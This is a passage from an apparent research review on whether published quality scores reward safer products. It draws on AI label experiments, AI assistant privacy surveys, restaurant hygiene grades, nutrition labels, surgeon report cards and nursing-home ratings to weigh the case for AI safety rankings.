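Erlei and colleagues expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own. The label therefore made it worthwhile to use AI when six systems were bad, but people were still better off deciding for themselves when nine were bad.

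The label helped participants more when fewer systems were bad. With three bad systems, they made about 1.2 more correct decisions out of every ten when they had the label, and with six, about 0.8 more. With nine, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

The label changed which systems people used, but it had no clear effect on how often they used AI. With or without labels, people used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when bad systems were common. Across both groups, participants handed over about 60% of decisions to AI when three systems were bad and 33% when nine were bad.

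Another group of 30 participants saw data quality as well as accuracy, so they could identify the one good system among nine bad ones. They almost always avoided the bad systems, but they gave only 57.7% of their decisions to a system that was right 90% of the time. As a result, they each lost the equivalent of about five correct answers. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control or continued to distrust AI, but the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

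The switch from bad systems to good ones is encouraging for a race to the top, because a developer gains if a score brings it customers from worse rivals, even if total AI use stays the same. But the reluctance to use a clearly good system limits how much business a developer can win with an excellent score.

In both results, quality means accuracy and data quality, and a wrong answer cost the participant money. Participants didn't have to choose between a better system for themselves and a safer one for strangers. The experiment shows that people can respond to an imperfect score. Because the sellers were simulated, with fixed quality and a fixed cost to use, it can't show whether developers would then improve their systems or learn to game the label.

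### Labels and stated preferences

More direct evidence on trust and ethics comes mostly from surveys and hypothetical choices. Findings are mixed on whether labels make people trust an AI system more. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a paper on software that gives investment advice, cites evidence that seals of approval raised trust in online shops, but also a 2024 study that found no effect of AI certification labels. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) cites other research in which AI labels increased trust. One proposed explanation is that labels work best for systems that people find moderately trustworthy, and do little for those they already trust or strongly distrust.

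Wording alone can change people's impressions. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (2024), 478 participants read about AI in cars. Calling the AI "trustworthy" instead of "reliable" made it seem easier to use and more benevolent, but didn't change how participants judged specific scenarios. If a flattering word can improve impressions without any test result behind it, some developers may find it cheaper to improve their labels than their models.

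A choice experiment makes people give up one feature to get another, so it shows more about what they value than a question about trust does. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to choose between two AI systems for medical treatment, loan decisions or education. Each participant made 11 choices, and each system had four features from a list of 11 ethical principles.

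Privacy mattered most, followed by fairness and transparency. Avoiding harm was also listed but ranked lower. The differences were modest. Carroll and colleagues estimated that about 56% of people would choose a system offering privacy over an otherwise identical one offering solidarity, the least valued principle.

The largest group, 47% of participants, showed no particular preference except for responsibility. Carroll and colleagues call these people "ethically disengaged" and take the result as support for regulation. If these participants behave the same way as customers, a developer would gain little from them by improving ethical features other than responsibility. The experiment included no prices, so it can't show what anyone would pay.

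### The price of privacy

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) did include prices. Zou, who works at the company Profound, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Each made six choices between two hypothetical subscription plans and could reject both. The plans differed in price, whether people reviewed the user's conversations, whether the developer trained its model on those conversations, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

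Zou put a dollar value on each feature by comparing its effect on users' choices with the effect of price. For example, ruling out human review raised the chance that a user would choose a plan by 11.6 percentage points, about as much as a price cut of $11.20 a month.

| Promise to the user | Stated value per month | Change in the chance of choosing the plan |
|---|---|---|
| No human review of conversations | $11.20 | +11.6 points |
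| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | +6.7 points |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 | +3.1 points |

Respondents valued avoiding human review at $9.45 for non-sensitive tasks and $15.24 for highly sensitive ones. Hospitals and law firms might therefore pay more for protection than the average user, although the survey covered only individuals.

More than 80% of users said they were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60% didn't know whether their assistant's developer trained on their conversations. Users who did know had adopted, on average, 0.34 more of the five protective measures Zou counted, such as using temporary chats and deleting their history. Each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with 0.17 more measures.

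This might mean clear information changes behaviour more than worry does, which would be a reason to display scores prominently. But people who intend to protect themselves may be more likely to look up the policy, and the survey can't show which explanation is right.

Trust also predicted market share poorly. Among people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT, 59% ranked Claude as more trustworthy. But ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of all users, and Claude for 7%. Claude's share was higher for coding, at 33%, which suggests that usefulness for a particular task attracts customers more than general trust does.

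People may also come to trust an assistant by using it. About 76% of Claude's users placed it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of people who knew of it but didn't use it. Zou can't tell whether using Claude made people trust it or whether people who trusted it were more likely to use it.

### Paying to avoid a known harm

Hypothetical choices may overstate what people will pay. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), 610 participants made choices that affected their actual earnings. They could let an AI assistant use their personal data to pick products. This earned them more at first, but the data could leak to a pricing algorithm that would offer them a worse deal.

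Each participant later bid for a label that guaranteed no leak in a second round. The auction rules made it best for people to bid exactly what they thought the label was worth. On average, bids matched or exceeded the theoretical optimum, so people didn't undervalue the guarantee.

This is some of the best evidence that people will pay for credible assurance about AI. But the harm fell on the person who paid, and the label removed the risk completely. The researchers also decided how much a leak would cost, so the bids can't be used as a market price for privacy, let alone for safety.

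Participants also reacted differently to known and vague risks. When they knew that the chance of a leak was 30%, about half used the assistant, the same share as in a comparison group that faced an equally costly random charge. When they knew only that the chance was between 10% and 50%, the threat of a leak made them less willing to use the assistant than the threat of a random charge did. A developer with a mediocre safety record might therefore gain customers by publishing a precise figure, if buyers would otherwise imagine a worse one. Dranove and Jin's cigarette example shows that disclosure can also alarm customers who hadn't worried before.

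### Companies as buyers

Answers from individual users are weak evidence about sales to businesses, because an employer often chooses the assistant. In Zou's survey, 72% of the people with a paid Microsoft Copilot plan had it through work or school, compared with 21% for ChatGPT. An employee who would pay $11.20 a month for more privacy has no direct effect on sales if the employer picks the plan.

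Companies have more reason to care about safety than individuals do, because they can lose customers or face lawsuits over an AI system's mistakes. A large buyer can also afford specialist staff to read a safety report, and it can refuse to sign a contract until the developer answers its questions, whereas an individual can only accept the published terms. Developers that focus on business customers tend to be more transparent, which fits this argument but doesn't prove it.

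A company that handles thousands of conversations a day also gets some of the feedback that made receivers more sceptical in Jin and colleagues' game. It should learn about common faults quickly, but it may see too few rare ones to judge a developer's silence correctly. The participants in these experiments were students or members of the public, so the results don't show how a purchasing department behaves. Companies may also care mainly about their own losses, as the hospital group did in the earlier example.

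### Did a controversy move customers?

Market share is a rough check on whether users act on their objections to a developer's conduct. *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half* (Pearl, 2026) reported estimates from the data firm Sensor Tower that ChatGPT's share of the AI assistant market fell from more than 50% at the start of 2026 to 46.4% on 31 May. In March, OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon while Anthropic was in a public dispute over military uses of AI.

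ChatGPT's market share fell around the time of the controversy, but other changes may also explain the fall. ChatGPT began to carry advertisements in the same year, according to Ferra.ru's *Доля ChatGPT на рынке ИИ-помощников впервые упала ниже 50%* (2026), and Zou's survey suggests that many users dislike sponsored answers. Hale (2026), in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, emphasised the growing popularity of Google's Gemini and noted that ChatGPT still had more than a billion monthly users. A leader's share can fall even if no users leave, because rivals may attract new users faster.

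To estimate the effect of the controversy, researchers would need a comparison group, such as users in countries where the story got little attention. Even a clear effect would show only that some customers react to a political dispute. They might not react the same way to a two-point difference in a safety score.

### The missing estimate

There is no good estimate of how much more buyers will pay for a safer AI model. Zou's figures come closest, but they are hypothetical and concern privacy. The lack of an estimate matters because the size of any race to the top depends on the reward for a better score.

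A cloud platform could directly measure how much a high safety ranking increases a model's sales. Microsoft, for example, could show its safety ranking to a random half of new customers on Foundry and hide it from the rest for a few months. If the safest models sold better to customers who saw the ranking, the difference would be the ranking's effect on real purchases. Random discounts on some models would show how large a price cut produces the same increase in sales. Since many of these customers are companies, the test would also provide evidence about business buyers.

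## Food: restaurant hygiene grades and nutrition labels

Los Angeles County began putting hygiene grades in restaurant windows in January 1998, and economists could compare customer spending before and after. For years this case was the leading evidence that publishing safety scores makes products safer, but part of that evidence did not hold up when it was re-examined.

### The Los Angeles grades

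Over three evenings in November 1997, a local CBS station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county's supervisors voted unanimously for grade cards. The county had inspected restaurants for years, but restaurants hadn't displayed the results. Under the new system, a score of 90 to 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. A restaurant that scored below 70 got a card showing its score.

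*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) combined inspection records with confidential sales-tax data for about 13,500 restaurants and with hospital admissions across California. Average inspection scores rose from about 75 in 1996 to about 90 in late 1998. Much of that rise came from changes in the scoring rules, including the removal of a subjective overall mark, which added about 8 points. Jin and Leslie attributed 4.4 points to compulsory grade cards.

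Customers responded too. Before the grade cards, a change in a restaurant's hygiene had no detectable effect on its revenue. Once posting was compulsory, revenue rose by 5.7% at A restaurants, which was nearly $15,000 a year for an average one. It rose by only 0.7% at B restaurants and fell by about 1% at C restaurants, so moving from a B to an A was worth about 5% of revenue. The reward for a better AI safety score might well be smaller, because diners risk their own health at a dirty restaurant, while an unsafe AI may harm people other than the customer who chose it.

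Higher scores might only have reflected more lenient inspectors. Jin and Leslie found a spike at exactly 90 points and concluded that inspectors were probably ignoring occasional violations to lift restaurants to an A. To check for real improvement, they looked at violations involving the building itself, such as poor ventilation, which would be harder for an inspector to overlook because a colleague could notice them at the next visit. These violations fell by about 19%.

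Hospital data seemed to confirm that the grades reduced foodborne illness. In 1998, admissions for foodborne illness fell by 13% in Los Angeles and rose by 3% in the rest of California. As a second comparison, Jin and Leslie used admissions for other digestive disorders, which cleaner kitchens shouldn't affect. They estimated that the grades reduced hospitalizations for foodborne illness by about 20%, and that customers switching to cleaner restaurants couldn't explain all of the drop.

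Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide later adopted restaurant grades. Officials or commentators cited the hospital finding in 61% of the adoption debates that researchers identified.

### The outbreak before the grades

*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) began with plans for a randomised trial of restaurant grades in Seattle and the surrounding King County. The researchers at first assumed that the 20% figure was right, but hospitalizations for foodborne illness varied so much by chance that a trial would struggle to detect even an effect of that size. To find out why Los Angeles had looked so different, they extended the hospital data from five years to 1983–2009 and added state records of illnesses that doctors and laboratories must report.

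The longer record shows that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history struck Southern California and peaked around 1994. Its main source appears to have been contaminated eggs from one large ranch. Egg producers responded with testing, vaccination and stricter procedures, and infections were still falling when Los Angeles restaurants began posting grades. Jin and Leslie's hospital data began in 1995, after the peak, and the outbreak had largely spared the north of the state. By comparing Los Angeles with the rest of California, they therefore credited the grades with a decline that had started years earlier.

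Neighbouring Orange County didn't grade its restaurants, but it had the same outbreak. The table gives reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people.

| Year | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Between 1997 and 1998, the rate fell by 3.9 cases per 100,000 in Los Angeles and by 8.3 in Orange County. A simple difference-in-differences calculation would suggest that grading left the Los Angeles rate 4.4 cases per 100,000 higher than it would otherwise have been. Two counties and two years are too little data to support that conclusion, but the figures show how much the estimated effect depends on the comparison group.

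Ho and colleagues then applied Jin and Leslie's statistical model to the other southern counties, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. None of them had introduced grades that year, although San Diego and Riverside had already been grading restaurants for decades. The model still produced an estimated drop in foodborne hospitalizations of about 24%, compared with about 27% when Ho and colleagues used it on Los Angeles.

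The model also wrongly assumed that foodborne and other digestive admissions followed the same trend in the comparison counties. From 1995–97 to 1998–99, foodborne admissions fell by about 17% in both Los Angeles and the rest of the south, while other digestive admissions rose by 8% or 9% in both. Those figures imply that grading had no effect. But the model estimated the shared trend as a fall of about 5%, so Los Angeles seemed to have unusually few foodborne admissions and unusually many of the other kind. The model added the two gaps together and produced an estimated benefit of about 24%.

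Jin and Leslie (2019) published a reply under the same title. They found that admissions in Los Angeles had still fallen markedly compared with central and northern California, but not significantly compared with the rest of southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles grades might have had spillover effects across the region. For example, a restaurant chain might clean up all its kitchens because some of them now had grades.

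In *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) answered that such spillovers were implausible. The southern counties cover more than 55,000 square miles. Inspectors visited each of the roughly 20,000 restaurants in Los Angeles only once or twice a year, so any benefit should have appeared there first and spread gradually. Instead, the estimated effect was the same size throughout the south in the first quarter of 1998. Spillovers would also have undermined the original study, which compared Los Angeles with its neighbours on the assumption that the grades didn't affect them.

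Handan-Nader and Ho also added hospital data from two earlier years, 1993 and 1994. With the added data, illness trends in northern California and Los Angeles differed before grading began, so the north was a poor comparison group. Jin and Leslie accepted that results from the corrected model were more trustworthy, and both sides agreed that Los Angeles and the rest of southern California had similar trends.

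The trial in Seattle and King County went ahead, using reported illnesses instead of hospitalizations. It had an 85% chance of detecting a 20% reduction in them, and it found no evidence that grading improved health.

The outbreak explains both the timing and the geography of the decline better than spillovers do. The grades may still have affected health. In the corrected model with the longer data series and the southern counties as the comparison group, the margin of error runs from a fall of about 14% in foodborne hospitalizations to a rise of about 23%.

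Neither Ho and colleagues nor the rejoinder re-examined Jin and Leslie's findings on inspection scores and revenue. The Los Angeles case therefore still supports the claims that customers respond to a prominent grade and that sellers then raise their scores, but it is no longer good evidence that fewer people fell ill. Anyone who studies an AI safety ranking will also find it difficult to show that the ranking reduced harm, and will need a record of harm that is separate from the score and begins several years before the ranking.

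### When almost everyone gets an A

Jin and Leslie had warned that lenient inspectors might make the grades less useful over time. In *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho (2012) examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten other jurisdictions and found two ways grades could lose their value. San Diego gave nearly every restaurant the same grade, while New York's grades varied but were a poor guide to which restaurants were clean.

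San Diego began grading restaurants in 1947. In November 2011, 8,933 of its 8,941 graded restaurants had an A, eight had a B and none had a C. Of all the establishments that inspectors scored, 703 had exactly 90 points, the minimum for an A, and two had 89. Inspectors had some discretion over how many points to deduct. One said that some colleagues would give a B to a restaurant with 89 points, but that a warning was more usual. A restaurant that got a low grade could pay for another inspection. Nearly a quarter of the restaurants that scored below 90 got an A within a day.

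Six decades of grading may have made San Diego's restaurants very clean, as Ho acknowledges, but diners can't use the grades to choose between restaurants that all have an A, and a restaurant with an A can't improve its grade by getting cleaner. Posting the underlying scores in the window would have given customers more information. A restaurant that scored 95 or more had an 80% chance of scoring that high again at its next routine inspection, while one that scored less than 95 had a 47% chance.

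An AI platform could end up in San Diego's position if most of its models met the standard for the top grade. It could then raise the standard or show exact scores, but exact scores help only if they are reliable.

### When the score is mostly noise

New York introduced letter grades for restaurants in July 2010. Inspectors add points for violations, so lower scores are better. Fewer than 14 points earns an A, 14 to 27 a B, and 28 or more a C. About three fifths of the restaurants inspected each month received an A, so the grades varied enough for customers to use them when choosing where to eat.

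In New York, a restaurant's score in one inspection cycle explained less than 2% of the variation in scores in the next, compared with about a quarter in San Diego. Restaurants with an A-range score on their first inspection had a 37% chance of getting another in the next cycle, and those with a C-range score had a 20% chance of moving up to an A. Per Se, a restaurant with three Michelin stars, scored 23 violation points, then 8 on reinspection, then 41 at the start of the next cycle.

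Some of this variation came from the inspectors. Although the city was supposed to assign them at random, a 2009 audit found that some gave average scores of about 15 points and others about 50. Ho thinks the complexity of the rules is one likely cause. New York had 98 kinds of violation in 2005, most of them with four or five levels of severity. A restaurant got 8 violation points for two hot dishes at the wrong temperature, for instance, and 9 for three. San Diego's simpler scheme left less room for inspectors to differ.

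Inspectors also cite fewer violations as the day goes on. The Counter, a news site about food, reported research showing that the number falls by 3.2% with each further inspection in a day. At that rate, the fifth restaurant of the day gets about 12% fewer citations than it would have got as the first. Inspectors become stricter after visiting a bad kitchen, and each extra violation there raises the count at the next restaurant by 1.5%. Fatigue doesn't affect automated tests of AI models, but experts who grade companies by hand might show similar effects.

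New York's scores also bunched at 13 points, the worst score that still earned an A. Before grading, 1,424 inspections ended with 13 points and 1,784 with 14. Afterwards, 3,923 ended with 13 and 1,416 with 14. Restaurants may have cleaned up just enough to get the better grade, or inspectors may have been generous. The bunching was strongest in reinspections, which restaurants knew to expect about a month after a poor first result. Average scores got slightly worse over the period, which is evidence against a general improvement in hygiene.

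Restaurants had other ways to avoid displaying a bad grade. A restaurant that did badly on reinspection could post a "grade pending" card until its hearing, and few customers would have known how to interpret it. Almost no restaurant inspected in December 2011 displayed a B or C from that inspection. Several pizzerias reportedly registered as supermarkets or wholesalers, which the city didn't grade.

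Grading also used up inspectors' time. Ho found that New York moved inspections away from the riskiest restaurants to settle the grades of safer ones, and he found no discernible reduction in foodborne illness. If developers kept asking for retests to gain a point or two, an AI certifier with a small staff could likewise have less time for the most dangerous systems.

*Is Public Grading Worth the Costs?* is more favourable to New York. It found that restaurants complied better with food safety rules after grading began, though the effect on sales tended toward zero just after the change. Customers may still have moved from C restaurants to A restaurants, which would leave total sales flat. If they didn't, restaurants may have improved for other reasons, such as avoiding extra inspections.

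### Restaurants that can choose whether to post

Los Angeles also offers a partial test of unraveling. The county issued a grade card to every restaurant it inspected, but each of its 88 cities decided whether to make posting compulsory. Inspection scores rose by 3.25 points where posting was voluntary, compared with 4.4 points where it was compulsory. Restaurants may have expected to lose customers if they didn't post their cards. They may also have been preparing for a compulsory rule, which most cities adopted within a year.

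The revenue figures fit the theory less well. Where posting was voluntary, revenue rose 3.3% at restaurants with an A, but Jin and Leslie couldn't detect a difference between this gain and the change at restaurants with lower grades. They suggest that news coverage had made people think posting was mandatory everywhere. Customers who saw no card would then have assumed that the inspector hadn't come yet, so a restaurant with a B could hide its grade without losing much revenue, as Dye's model of disclosure predicts.

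Before 1998, restaurants could have posted their latest inspection results in the window, but they didn't. Jin and Leslie think the lack of a standard format may have been the reason. A homemade poster with a score of 87 out of 100 means little to a diner who has never seen another restaurant's score. AI developers may face a similar problem when each reports results from different tests.

Maricopa County in Arizona provides a better test, because it made its grades voluntary in 2011. It still inspected every restaurant, but let each one decide whether to have its A, B, C or D made public. *Incomplete Disclosure*, by Bederson, Jin and colleagues, used inspections from 2007 to 2013 and found that only 58% of inspections under the new system led to a grade being posted online. Restaurants with worse results were generally less likely to disclose, as the theory predicts. But among A restaurants,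 the best disclosed less often than the weaker ones.

After considering other explanations, Bederson and colleagues concluded that the best restaurants were probably countersignaling, or showing confidence by not trying to prove their quality. This can be rational if customers have other information, such as reviews. Suppose a meal is worth $50 at an excellent restaurant, $40 at a decent one and $20 at a poor one. Excellent restaurants always get good reviews, poor ones always get bad reviews, and decent ones are equally likely to get either. Excellent and decent restaurants both qualify for an A.

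If only the decent restaurants post their grades, customers pay $40 for a meal at any restaurant that posts an A. At restaurants that don't post a grade, they pay $50 if the reviews are good, because only excellent restaurants fit that description, and $20 if the reviews are bad. An excellent restaurant therefore earns more by not posting its grade. A decent restaurant that didn't post its grade would earn $50 or $20 depending on its reviews, or $35 on average, so it prefers to post its A and charge $40.

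An excellent restaurant may not post a broad grade that decent restaurants also receive, so a buyer who assumes the worst about every seller that doesn't disclose will sometimes be wrong. An exact score would remove this reason for not posting, because it would distinguish the excellent restaurant from the decent ones. An AI developer with a strong reputation could likewise decline to seek a certificate that its weaker rivals also hold. A platform that ranked every unscored model last would then mislead its customers.

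### Fat labels on salad dressing

Nutrition labels allow a cleaner comparison of voluntary and compulsory disclosure, because the same products were sold under both rules. The Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 made labels compulsory on most packaged food in the United States from 1994. Before that, manufacturers could usually choose whether to print them. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) compares sales of salad dressings before and after the change, using checkout data from supermarkets in New York State.

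Under the voluntary rule, all the low-fat dressings had labels, but most of the fattier ones didn't. Unraveling had therefore started but stopped well short of the worst product. The unlabelled dressings varied considerably in fat content, and shoppers had no easy way to tell them apart.

When labels became compulsory, the dressings with the most fat lost market share. If shoppers had already assumed the worst about every unlabelled dressing, they couldn't have learned anything worse from a label. The result suggests that they had assumed the fattiest dressings were about average for the unlabelled group, or hadn't thought about the missing label at all. The receivers in Jin, Luca and Martin's laboratory game made a similar mistake.

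The law applied nationwide, so Mathios had no similar stores without compulsory labels to compare. Some of the shift may have come from a growing taste for low-fat food or from publicity about the new labels. The change in market share also shows only that shoppers switched among existing dressings, which is a smaller effect than manufacturers changing their recipes.

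## Health care: surgeon report cards and nursing-home stars

The death rate among a surgeon's patients depends partly on how ill they were, and surgeons have some say over which patients they accept. They can therefore improve their scores by turning away sicker patients. Restaurants can't improve their hygiene scores by choosing their customers, because those scores depend on the kitchen.

### Publishing surgeons' death rates

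In December 1990, New York's health department began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery, in which a surgeon uses a blood vessel from elsewhere in the body to carry blood around a blocked artery. The first reports covered hospitals, and in 1992 the state began to name individual surgeons. Pennsylvania began publishing figures for both hospitals and surgeons in November 1992.

Raw death rates would penalise surgeons who take difficult cases, so both states adjusted for risk. A formula predicts how many of a surgeon's patients will die, based on the patients' recorded illnesses, and the report card compares this prediction with the actual number of deaths. But a surgeon who examines a patient usually learns more than the formula accounts for.

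Suppose the formula includes whether a patient has diabetes but not how severe it is, and predicts that 4% of diabetic patients will die. Half of them have mild diabetes and a 2% risk of death, and the other half have severe diabetes and a 6% risk. A surgeon of average skill who operates on all of them loses 4%, as predicted. If the same surgeon turns away the severe cases, the death rate drops to 2% while the prediction stays at 4%, so the surgeon appears twice as safe with no gain in skill.

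*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) gives two further reasons for surgeons to avoid very sick patients, even if the formula includes everything the surgeon knows. First, weak surgeons do almost as well as good ones on easy cases, so they can hide their weakness by taking only those. Second, luck affects results more with sick patients. If a surgeon accepts ten people who each have a 20% risk of dying, the formula predicts two deaths, but there is a 12% chance that four or more will die. A surgeon may care more about avoiding the bottom of a public ranking than about an equal chance of reaching the top.

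In a 1996 survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of cardiac surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find surgeons for their severely ill patients. Other surveys suggested the report cards had little effect on decisions.

### Following every heart-attack patient

To find out what happened to the patients whom surgeons turned away, Dranove and colleagues studied elderly people admitted to hospital with a heart attack. Surgeons couldn't select this group, because a heart attack is an emergency and patients almost always stay at the hospital where they first arrive. The report cards therefore shouldn't have changed who was in it. Bypass surgery is an important treatment after a heart attack, and in 1994, 16% of these patients had it within a year. It is usually planned in advance,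 which gives surgeons time to refuse a patient.

The data came from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, and covered about 1.8 million heart-attack patients from 1987 to 1994. Dranove and colleagues used difference-in-differences to compare New York and Pennsylvania with all other states. As a check, they repeated the comparison using only the neighbouring states of Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey as controls. They measured how ill patients were by the cost of their hospital care in the year before admission.

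| Change in patients' earlier hospital costs, 1990 to 1994 | Heart-attack patients | Bypass patients |
|---|---|---|
| New York and Pennsylvania | +8.5% | −7.0% |
| Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey | +8.6% | −1.6% |
| All other states | +9.4% | +0.1% |

The health of heart-attack patients changed in much the same way everywhere, but bypass patients in the two report-card states became noticeably healthier. With further controls, Dranove and colleagues estimated that the report cards made bypass patients 4% to 5% less ill by this measure.

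The report cards also had a benefit in that more sick patients, who probably gain the most from a good hospital, began to reach one. Dranove and colleagues used teaching hospitals as a stand-in for high quality because the published rankings might reflect selection. By the cost measure, heart-attack patients admitted to teaching hospitals in the two states became about 13% sicker, while those at other hospitals changed little. The decline in illness severity among bypass patients occurred almost entirely at non-teaching hospitals.

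Better matching didn't prevent harm overall. The next table shows the changes, in percentage points, that the estimates imply for heart-attack patients who had been in hospital during the previous year and for healthier ones who hadn't. The first figure in each cell assumes that New York's report cards took effect in 1991, after the state named hospitals, and the second assumes 1993, after it named surgeons.

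| Within a year of the heart attack | Healthier patients | Sicker patients |
|---|---|---|
| Had bypass surgery | +0.81 / +1.39 | +0.16 / −0.13 |
| Had angioplasty | −1.73 / −0.96 | −1.50 / −1.72 |
| Returned to hospital with heart failure | −0.20 / −0.18 | +2.07 / +2.12 |
| Returned with another heart attack | −0.15 / −0.11 | +0.40 / +0.41 |
| Died | +0.37 / +0.13 | +0.35 / +0.82 |

Surgeons performed more bypass operations, but the extra ones went to healthier patients, who gained little from them. Sicker patients had no more bypasses than before and fewer angioplasties, in which a doctor opens a blocked artery with a small balloon. All patients waited longer for treatment. The rise in heart failure among sicker patients is very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence on deaths is weaker, because only the 0.82-point increase was statistically significant. Hospital spending rose by about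 4% per heart-attack patient, but the rise was smaller and could have been due to chance when Dranove and colleagues used only the neighbouring states for comparison.

Dranove and colleagues concluded that, at least in the short run, the report cards raised costs and made patients worse off. The evidence that surgeons selected healthier patients is strong because it comes from the surveys, the comparison with neighbouring states and the contrast between the two groups of patients. The size of the harm is harder to explain. Of every 100 sicker patients, at most about two missed a bypass or an angioplasty, yet about two more returned with heart failure. Missed procedures could account for that whole increase only if nearly every patient who missed one came back. The researchers suggest that delays and a general caution about invasive treatment did some of the damage, but they couldn't observe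 that caution directly. Only two states had report cards, so some other change in their hospitals could also have contributed.

### How surgery could look better

Several studies of New York reached the opposite conclusion. Hannan and colleagues in 1994 and Peterson and colleagues in 1998 found that bypass surgery improved greatly after the state began publishing death rates. Other researchers described how this might have happened. For example, one poorly rated hospital changed how it cared for patients, and highly rated hospitals and surgeons gained market share.

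These studies looked only at people who had the operation. Suppose 1,000 people need a bypass. Of these, 800 are fairly healthy and have a 2% risk of dying in surgery, and 200 are very sick and have a 20% risk. If surgeons operate on everyone, 56 patients die, or 5.6%. Now suppose surgeons turn away 100 of the very sick patients, who have a 30% risk of dying without the operation. Of the 900 patients who still have surgery, 36 die, so the published death rate falls to 4.0%. But 30 of the patients turned away also die, so total deaths rise from 56 to 66.

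Surgery might also become safer. If surgeons in the example reduced deaths among their patients by a tenth, the published rate would fall further, to 3.6%, but about 62 people would still die, up from 56 before the report cards. Researchers could then correctly find both that surgeons had improved and that more people had died, because the first finding would cover only surgical patients and the second would cover everyone who needed surgery.

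When Dranove and colleagues applied their method to bypass patients alone, they found the same improvement as the earlier studies. Deaths within a year of surgery fell by about one percentage point in the report-card states. They attribute this to healthier patients rather than better care, but their data can't fully settle the question, because deaths fell by about as much among patients who had been in hospital the year before as among those who hadn't. If selection explains the whole decline, surgeons must have been choosing healthier patients within each group, using information missing from Medicare's records. That is plausible, since selection depends on surgeons' extra knowledge, but some of the improvement may have been real.

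The study also covers at most the first four years of the report cards. The long-run effect could be positive, because weak surgeons may stop doing bypasses and others may work to improve their skills.

Dranove and colleagues suggest scoring hospitals on everyone who arrives with an illness, instead of everyone who has a particular operation. A hospital that refused surgery to its sickest heart-attack patients would then still have their deaths counted in its score. California and Wisconsin already published death rates by illness. Dranove and colleagues found no robust evidence that surgeons there shifted bypasses toward healthier patients, and heart-failure readmissions fell by 0.6 percentage points compared with states without report cards. Those two states used cruder data, so their report cards may simply have influenced doctors less. Pennsylvania later began reporting outcomes for heart-attack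 patients too.

### Care that the nursing-home scores left out

U.S. nursing homes offer a test of whether a score draws effort away from what it doesn't measure. In April 2002, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees them, began publishing comparable quality measures for every home in six pilot states, then extended the scheme nationwide. One measure was the share of residents who needed help with daily activities such as dressing.

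Public inspectors continued to check each nursing home on about 190 aspects of care and management. The published measures covered only some of these, so researchers could see what happened to the rest. Families could also look up the other inspection results, but these were hard to compare.

Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that after disclosure began, nursing homes improved on the reported dimensions of quality and got worse on the unreported ones. Lu found no evidence that homes had cut staff or other resources that affect quality. The multitask model predicts this pattern when two kinds of work compete for the same employees. For example, helping a resident to dress independently can take a nurse longer than dressing the resident, which leaves less time for other work.

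The result doesn't show that care became worse overall, because nobody knew how much each dimension of care mattered to residents' health. Lu points out in a related paper, *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, that if the reported dimensions matter most, moving effort toward them may be a better use of limited staff.

In the related paper, Lu also tested whether an organisation's mission protects unscored care. She compared 1,035 nonprofit homes with 4,244 for-profit ones during the months when only some states had the new measures. Nonprofits had fewer inspection violations overall, but after disclosure they improved on the reported dimensions and got worse on the others, just as for-profit homes did. Nonprofits that relied more on donations did worse on the unreported dimensions. This supports the earlier point that a score can displace unscored work even at conscientious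 organisations.

### How families responded to the stars

Lu found that demand became sensitive to the published measures after 2002. During the pilot, phone inquiries about nursing homes more than doubled, and visits to the quality pages on Medicare's website increased tenfold. In the pilot states, 77% of homes said the scheme was partly responsible for their efforts to improve.

In 2008, CMS added an overall rating of one to five stars, which combines ratings for inspections, staffing and quality measures. Werner, Konetzka and Polsky (2016), in *Changes in Consumer Demand Following Public Reporting of Summary Quality Ratings*, estimated that one-star homes typically lost 8% of their market share as a result, and five-star homes gained more than 6%. A one-star home that would have had 10% of the local market had about 9.2% instead. The loss is large enough for an owner to notice, but most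 of the home's would-be customers still chose it. Families may have little choice if they need a place quickly or want one nearby, and few residents move once they have settled in.

Some nursing homes responded to the stars by competing on quality. *Written Testimony of Susan Feng Lu* (2023), given to a Senate committee, describes research showing that the stars encouraged homes in competitive markets to improve. Lu's own work found that the stars began to affect which senior managers kept their jobs.

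But Yelp ratings influenced demand more than the government's stars did in areas where many people used the review site or where consumers had low to moderate levels of education. Homes with higher Yelp ratings had higher profits, but Lu and colleagues found little evidence that the ratings led homes to improve care. Buyers can therefore reward a score without getting sellers to improve the product, even when a more informative score is free.

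### Falls and diagnoses that homes report themselves

A basic weakness of the quality measures is that nursing homes supply much of the data. Staff regularly assess each resident and send the results to CMS, which uses them to calculate figures such as the share of residents who have been seriously injured in a fall. A home can improve that figure by preventing falls or by not reporting them.

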